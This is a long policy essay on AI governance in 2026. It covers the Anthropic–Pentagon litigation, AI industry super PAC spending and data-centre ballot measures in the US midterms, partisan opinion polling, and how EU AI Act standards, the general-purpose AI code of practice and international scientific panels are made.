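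Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's covers too much. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and a refusal denies the user a function. The government can reply that the secretary must still find a significant risk and have no milder remedy available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude, so these requirements may not restrain a secretary much.

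On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

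The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, former military service secretaries and employees of OpenAI and Google among Anthropic's supporters in court. That mix does not fit Trump's description of the dispute as one between left and right. The one brief listed for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

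### Who should set the limits?

A company knows best how its model fails, and in a free society it can normally decline work it thinks is wrong. In 2016 the drug maker Pfizer stopped selling its products for use in executions. States then looked for other suppliers and methods, so Pfizer's refusal did not decide whether anyone would be executed. Anthropic's refusal had a similarly limited effect, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The argument for letting companies refuse is weaker when there are fewer competitors. If only one company had a model good enough to defend military networks, its terms of use would amount to defence policy that nobody had voted for.

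The case for the president starts from that danger. Soldiers need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains of the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief". Voters also choose the president and can vote a president out over a bad decision, but they can't do either to a company's chief executive.

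This argument depends heavily on what counts as "lawful". In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought Americans' phone location data without warrants because it did not think the law required them. A person can search a few such records by hand, but a capable model could combine them with other purchased data to follow millions of people, and the government could call that lawful too. Voters can't easily punish a president for such surveillance if they don't know about it. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that is a department policy, which a secretary can change.

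Judges can make the government give reasons, and they can protect a company that an angry president wants to ruin. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue without Lin's March order. But judges can only apply existing law. Neither court decided whether the military should use AI to watch Americans or to kill without supervision, and they reached opposite results partly because Congress had written "adversary" in one law and "any person" in another.

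Congress has the strongest claim to set the general limits, because a statute would bind every supplier and every later president. It set similar limits after investigators revealed decades of domestic spying, when it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required warrants for much national-security wiretapping inside the United States. A new law could require a warrant before an agency used AI to assemble a profile of an American from purchased data. Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" would be much less alarming under such a law, because it would exclude the use that worried Anthropic.

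Such a law would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president whose powers it would reduce. Until one passes, contract terms may be the only barrier to a surveillance programme that the law allows, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that insists on such terms.

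## AI money and voters in the 2026 US elections

People who had made money from AI spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence the 2026 midterm elections for Congress, some to get stricter regulation of AI and some to prevent it. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups had backed in close races lost, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. A national swing to the Democrats would have produced much of this anyway, though many commentators took the results as a verdict on AI.

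### Two networks, each with an arm in both parties

Most of the money came through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

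Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded its parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $40 million in two donations, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. That condition restricts less than it seems to, because the donations can cover educational work and free other donors' money for campaigns. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC, with no such condition.

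Both networks have a super PAC for each party. Leading the Future spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Leading the Future needs allies in both parties because a federal law that overrides state laws would almost certainly need votes from both in the Senate. It promised to support members of either party committed to a national framework, NOTUS reports. It copied this approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that rewards allies in both parties and spends heavily against opponents.

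Public First also wants to stop AI safeguards from becoming one party's cause. Stewart said that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July 2026 the nonprofit began a $15 million project to build support among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

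The writer Molly White tracks both networks' federal filings in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The figures for Public First run to October.

| Spending on House and Senate races | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
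| Against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
| Total | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |

Public First appears to favour Democrats in this table because $13.2 million of its money went to one Democrat, Alex Bores. Outside his race, Republicans received 73 per cent of Public First's spending in support of candidates and 64 per cent of Leading the Future's. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who later sponsored the SAFE AI Act, was among Public First's larger beneficiaries, with about $1 million.

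In Florida's 25th District, the two networks' choices went against party stereotypes. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won.

### New York's 12th District

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

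Leading the Future therefore stopped Bores, its main target, but did not get an opponent of regulation into the seat. It may have cared more about warning other legislators. A state senator thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill now knows that the industry might spend $8 million against them, and that Bores lost even though supporters of regulation spent more than that defending him.

The attacks may not have decided the result. Lasher was a former aide to Jerrold Nadler, the congressman whose retirement opened the seat, and had his own supporters. Some of the attacks were also not about AI. An early advertisement criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration agency ICE. The network evidently doubted that Democratic voters would punish a candidate for regulating AI.

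### South Carolina's Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC that supports candidates who favour data centres, spent about $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

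The result was surprising because Trump had carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024. The money gave Andrews a memorable line of attack, but Democrats also took a Senate seat in Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that AI groups spent only $81,000 there. So a Republican could lose a seemingly safe Senate seat in 2026 with hardly any AI money in the race.

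### Why the published totals differ

Some published totals for AI money are several times as large as others, mainly because they count different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds up the two networks' spending in primaries. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, including those to groups that do not disclose their donors. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covers the most groups, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) repeats a figure that Leading the Future itself announced.

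| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million spent | Sledge | The two networks, in primaries only |
| $79 million spent | Sataua | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats |
| Over $140 million raised | Axios | Leading the Future and its affiliates, by April 2026 |
| Over $180 million given | Campaign Legal Center | AI companies, executives and investors, to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups |
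| Over $237 million raised | Tech Oversight Project | 17 PACs, by June 2026 |
| $250 million spent | White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The lower figures are fairly consistent with each other. The two networks' spending in White's trackers adds up to about $61 million, roughly $10 million more than they spent in the primaries. Smaller groups, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, presumably spent most of the remaining $18 million of the $79 million total.

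Meta's spending explains part of the gap between the lower and higher figures. Meta put $110 million into its own super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Much of that money was for fighting state AI bills and influencing state politics, so totals for House and Senate races leave it out. Transfers between committees can also inflate a total. American Mission raised only $250,000 from donors but spent $16.3 million. Leading the Future supplied most of the rest, so adding up every committee's income counts that money twice.

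Even for a single race, estimates vary. They range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million for the AI money supporting Graham, probably because some estimates use earlier filings. The most useful total for judging influence on Congress is $79 million, although it excludes whatever the nonprofits spent on ads about issues rather than candidates.

### What a national swing hides

Suppose Republican margins fall by 8 points everywhere from the previous election, and a super PAC's advertising adds 1 point to the margin of a Republican who would have won by 5 without either change. That candidate loses by 2, even though the advertising helped. To measure the effect of AI spending, we would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

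The swing in 2026 was large. Two days after the election, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (2026). Republican groups with no particular interest in AI did as badly as the AI networks. The largest Republican Senate group spent $345 million on called general-election races, but only 3 per cent of it went to the winning side, compared with 100 per cent for its Democratic counterpart, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). AI super PACs accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the approximately $4 billion that all outside groups spent in the primaries and called general-election races.

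Win rates are also a poor measure, because a group can raise its own by backing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending in safe seats is more likely to earn the winners' gratitude than to change who wins.

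Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to link the results to AI by rating every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published, 13 were boosters. That count means little unless we know what share of Republicans in close races were boosters. If 80 per cent were, we should expect 12 boosters among the 15 losers even if AI had no effect on anyone's vote.

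Voters' own accounts also suggest a small effect. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that AI came last among the issues people said had driven their vote, at 1 per cent. But people aren't always good at explaining their votes, and someone angry about an electricity bill may have blamed a data centre but told the pollster "cost of living". Voters can also want action on AI without choosing a candidate because of it. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the poll's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

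Aronoff (2026) raises the possibility in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* that opposition to data centres decided a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District. Such opposition may have decided a few close races. Comparing neighbouring districts with and without proposed data centres would provide better evidence than the national result.

### The votes on data centres

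In the ballot measures, at least, people voted on data centres directly. Of the 41 measures in November, voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for large developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures. The progressive media group More Perfect Union counted 47, which would match the 41 in November plus six earlier in the year. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 77 per cent of the roughly 266,000 votes favoured restriction.

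That is fewer than 6,000 votes per measure, mostly in places where somebody had proposed a data centre or residents feared one. These voters would live with the noise and the demand for water and power, while the benefits would go mostly to people elsewhere. Dislike of data centres extends beyond these places. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in 2026 that they opposed having one in their own area. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a university poll in Ohio in which 71 per cent favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

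A vote against a data centre is still only loosely related to AI. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and saw no need for more, since Netflix and satellite navigation already worked. A resident who uses chatbots could vote for a ban because of the noise. Banning data centres in one Ohio town also wouldn't stop a model built elsewhere from helping someone attack a hospital.

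The measures are better evidence about party differences. At a Newsweek webinar that Mills reported on, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans voted in much the same way in the places that restricted data centres. Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress put the two parties close together on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Politicians' public records therefore differ most by party on the AI subject where voters of both parties have most clearly agreed. On climate, politicians also seem to have divided before their voters did.

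Some politicians noticed that their own voters disagreed with them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which again fits the national swing.

### Concern, regulation and trust by party

Pollsters studying opinion on AI more generally ask about at least three things: whether people are worried, whether they want rules, and whether they trust those who would make the rules. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked roughly 5,000 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In August 2024 it had asked roughly 5,400 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In spring 2025 it asked roughly 3,600 adults how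 much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI quickly, even if that meant fewer rules.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| Regulation will not go far enough (Pew) | 55% | 64% | 9 |
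| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 79% | 88% | 9 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 54% | 36% | 18 |

In 2025, Pew found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about AI. When it asked the same question in 2021, Republicans were more concerned, by 45 per cent to 31, but Democrats have since caught up.

The parties differ slightly more in their support for regulation, but large majorities of both chose safety rules in Gallup's survey even when the question included a downside. The wording helped, since "maintaining" rules sounds safer than imposing new ones, and people who cared only about data security would have given the same answer as people who feared a catastrophe. In these questions, neither Gallup nor Pew asked about licences, liability or a power to halt a release, which might divide people.

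Republicans and Democrats differed most on trust. Republicans were less eager for regulation but more confident that the country would do it well, probably because their party held the White House. If so, the gap would reverse under a Democratic president, and each party's voters would distrust AI regulation about half the time. That is an argument for a regulator that neither party sees as the president's, although creating one is now much harder.

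People gave all these answers before the June 2026 order against Anthropic and before the election, and none of the questions told them where the parties stood. Their answers may change once they know, as students' answers did when Cohen told them which party backed a welfare plan. Pew's survey is therefore good evidence that the parties' voters had not divided over worry about AI by 2025, but weak evidence that they won't divide later.

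### Does business win when nobody is watching?

Keeping AI out of party conflict could also mean that voters pay less attention to it, which could give companies more influence over AI policy. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on subjects that most voters ignore. Politicians who expect no reward from voters for mastering a technical subject defer to managers, who know it well and can afford lobbyists. Journalists also rely on the companies for information. When voters start paying attention, politicians have more to lose by siding with business, and its lobbying and expertise have less influence.

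Culpepper tested this mainly on the rules for hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about them, and managers generally got the rules they wanted whether the left or the right was in government. Executive pay drew much more public anger, and companies had less control over the outcome.

Parts of the AI story fit Culpepper's argument. California's legislators weakened SB 53 in committee, and New York's governor had the strictest part of the RAISE Act removed after technology companies lobbied against it. Hardly any voters followed either negotiation. The industry lost almost everywhere on data centres, which people can see from the road. The super PACs also behaved as Culpepper would expect. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October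 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In South Carolina, where voters did hear about the money, it became an argument against the candidate who benefited.

The 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws fits Culpepper's theory less well, because the proposal failed even though most voters had probably never heard of it. But AI companies did not all want the same thing, and the theory works best when business is united.

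Frontier AI regulation still has low salience by Culpepper's definition, which is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues. AI drove 1 per cent of votes in Buchanan's poll. Companies could therefore still write much of the law on dangerous models even if they lost every referendum on data centres.

If more voters followed AI policy, the rules might well get stricter. American accounting firms had fought off a ban on selling most consulting services to companies they audited. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the Senate voted 99–0 in July 2002 for a law that restricted such consulting and created a regulator for auditors. As with ozone, the fight drew wide public attention but was not partisan.

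After the financial crisis, Democrats passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large set of banking rules, with only three Republican votes in the Senate. In 2018, when bank regulation was no longer much in the news, 17 members of the Democratic caucus joined Senate Republicans to pass a bill loosening some of those rules. Partisanship made the law a target, but Democrats found it easier to help weaken it once the public was paying less attention.

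Attention to AI could still lead voters to associate it with one party. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and other Democrats will have noticed. If they make the same attack on every Republican, Republican politicians may start defending data centres out of party loyalty, and their voters could follow. A Republican who wanted to halt a dangerous model might then appear to be siding with the Democrats. Democratic candidates have good reason to take that risk, because they only need to win their own elections, while a safety law needs votes from both parties.

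An insulated agency runs a different risk under Culpepper's theory, because its work gets very little public attention. Insulating it from parties would not reduce its dependence on the companies it regulates, and might exclude the politicians who would otherwise have complained. If the agency published its findings, reporters and opposing politicians could use them to challenge a decision before it became final.

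## Standards bodies and scientific panels in the EU and internationally

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems but leaves some of the hardest decisions to two private standards bodies, which write the technical detail. If a company follows the resulting standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the law. Hardly any voters know that these bodies exist, which according to Culpepper's theory should help the companies that send staff to them.

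### How a standard gets its legal force

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and let people oversee the system, but the act describes these duties only in general terms. The EU has regulated products such as toys through similarly general requirements since 1985.

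The European Commission first asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Outsiders can comment on the draft, and the national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC normally vote on it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard has no legal effect until this reference is published.

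A company may interpret the act for itself instead of following the standards. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) expected few companies to do this, because following a standard is cheaper and safer. They expected the standards bodies, more than the legislators, to write the rules that companies would actually follow. For most high-risk systems, the company also checks its own compliance.

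### Acceptable risk

Article 9 of the act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk can be judged "acceptable", but it doesn't specify how much risk that is. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) cites a definition of acceptable risk as the level people accept given "the current values of society". Engineers on a standards committee have no special knowledge of those values.

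The EU has had this difficulty before, with medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, recount that the Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of making a device safer. The European version of the standard then required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs but to record the costs in a separate document, so a rule that sounded strict encouraged companies to hide the value judgement.

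A standard could instead set a numerical limit on risk. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). But somebody has to choose the limits, and it is harder to set them for wrongly refused loans or jobs than for deaths.

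### Acceptable bias

Bias involves a similar choice, because a system can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the system recognises reliable borrowers equally well in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Share of reliable borrowers approved | 90% | 90% |
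| Share of unreliable borrowers approved | 30% | 30% |
| Applicants approved | 78 | 66 |
| Share of approved applicants who default | 8% | 18% |

The system is fair in the sense that a reliable borrower has the same chance of a loan in either group, but it approves fewer people from group B. To approve 78 from each group, the bank would have to lend to 12 more people in group B, and at least six of them would default, because the system has turned away only six reliable borrowers there. If the bank wanted equal default rates instead, it would have to be stricter with group B and would probably refuse more reliable borrowers.

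More data can't determine which measure the bank should equalise. The convenor of the working group drafting the bias standard seems to have found this part difficult, since the outline in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* includes the heading "Measures of bias (help welcomed)".

The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards conflict on acceptable risk, which makes the drafters' task harder. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee that sets a limit on risk has interpreted the word "acceptable", but without a limit each company chooses its own.

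Drafters can avoid the choice by standardising procedures, for example by telling companies how to look for bias without limiting how much may remain. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) warns that this leaves the value judgements to developers. The first AI Act standard published in the Official Journal, in October 2026, covers companies' quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). A bank with excellent quality management could still use the system in the table.

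### Who writes the standards

JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' names. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched sites such as LinkedIn for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented corporations, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

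The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry had a majority. It later told the Ombudsman, citing a March 2025 questionnaire, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two claims may be compatible, because consultants could have called themselves independent in the questionnaire. Corporations make up 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, and including consultancies raises the figure to 55 per cent. Neither source is very reliable, since the sample covers only people who advertise their work online and the questionnaire covers only those who answered it.

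A large company's advantage is also greater than the numbers suggest, because it can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement before JTC 21 had done much work. They argued that consumer groups lack the money and experience to take part effectively, and that most communities that AI affects have never dealt with a standards body. The European Parliament has no binding veto over a standard. They also saw a constitutional risk, because EU case law restricts the Commission's freedom to delegate discretionary powers to private bodies. Having a private body write a standard looks more like such a delegation the more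 decisions about fundamental rights the standard involves.

### The case for delegating to standards bodies

Defenders of the system reply that legislators don't know how to test a credit model and that most people with that knowledge work in industry. The Commission argues that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. It also gives grants to groups that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental interests and small businesses. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade unions' confederation receives €366,000.

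The Commission can also reject a standard. It ruled that an existing international standard on AI management was unsuitable for the act, partly because its concept of risk differed from the act's. Officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 found several problems, including with the level of technical detail. If the final standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own specifications. Parliament and member states can object to a published standard, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw it.

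The Ombudsman largely accepted this defence on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had not committed maladministration and its review of standards was meaningful. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

The Commission's power to reject a standard is a good safeguard against one that plainly contradicts the law. It is less useful for judging acceptable risk, because the law gives the Commission no figure to compare the standard with. Adding more campaigners to the committee wouldn't supply that figure. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, favours wider participation but doubts that it would give standard-writers the political guidance they lack. Even if a trade unionist and a banker attended every meeting, they would have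 no authority to decide how many bad loans to accept for the sake of equal treatment.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, while it waited for standards. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to chair the drafting groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047. About 430 organisations and individuals answered an initial consultation, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code in July 2025, two months late.

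Early drafts of the code required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested, but they had to lobby the experts like everyone else. The final code requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model creates other serious risks, including to fundamental rights. The chairs could defend the shorter list on technical grounds, since discrimination often depends on how a business uses a model, but the list also determines whose safety gets the most attention.

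The code lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. California's SB 53 also lets developers set their own thresholds, although the AI Office has more power to challenge them than Californian officials do. Legislators left the detail to the code's drafters, and even the organisational rules they wrote need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a guide to a single commitment, about who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and check risks.

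About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the law and show their compliance in some other way.

### How late standards reopened the law

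JTC 21 was supposed to finish its standards by August 2025, a year before most duties for high-risk systems began, but missed the date. AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour varies from one run to the next and methods for evaluating it are immature, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. The experts also quarrelled over working methods and rules of participation, according to Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI quality consortium. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, too late for companies that had to comply that August.

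In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a bill to amend the act. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. It cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the later deadlines. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material.

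The delay had other causes besides late standards. In July 2025, dozens of chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission wanted to cut regulation to help European industry compete. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the omnibus through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. People who already wanted a pause could also argue that companies can't follow standards that don't exist, which supporters of the act found hard to answer.

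Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It approved the final text on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the political groups roughly from left to right.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
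|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

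The vote was partisan, in that a member's group predicted their vote well, but it did not divide left from right. Groups from the Greens to the centre-right mostly voted in favour, the three groups furthest to the right supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions, and most of the Left voted against. Nationality also mattered. Of the 73 French members who took part, 57 abstained, including many liberals and socialists whose groups supported the text (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*).

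### Did delegation settle the dispute?

Delegation probably settled some matters, such as how an AI system should record its activity. No party has campaigned on that, and engineers can agree on it among themselves. But delegation mostly postponed the dispute over acceptable risk and bias. Legislators left both undefined in 2024, and the committee struggled to define them. Because of the delay, the law returned to Parliament, which was less united in June 2026 than in March. The omnibus changed the dates but did not define acceptable risk, so the Commission will face the same question when it reviews the remaining standards.

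The postponement also made the law's deadlines less credible. A bank that prepared for August 2026 spent money that a slower competitor saved, and both now have some reason to expect another extension in 2027. By contrast, when legislators decided that AI tools for making nude images of real people were intolerable, they wrote the ban themselves within months. They still had to require "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which somebody will have to interpret, but no company has to wait for a committee to learn whether selling such a tool is legal.

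### The International AI Safety Report

Some international bodies avoid these value judgements by assessing evidence and leaving decisions to governments, as Jeffrey recommended scientists do. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations.

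Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, including a panel of advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report contains. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it harder for them to disown the summary later, but also lets each government press for softer wording.

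The United States declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. Governments don't have to approve the text, so the report was published anyway, but an American politician who dislikes the findings can now point out that the government never endorsed them. Sceptics may also doubt the report's neutrality because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has campaigned for stricter regulation. His advocacy doesn't show that any finding is wrong, and the other contributors can disagree with him, but it is a reason to rotate the chair.

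### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with more involvement from governments. More than 2,600 people applied. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 for three years from February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Their yearly report must include a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The co-chairs discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

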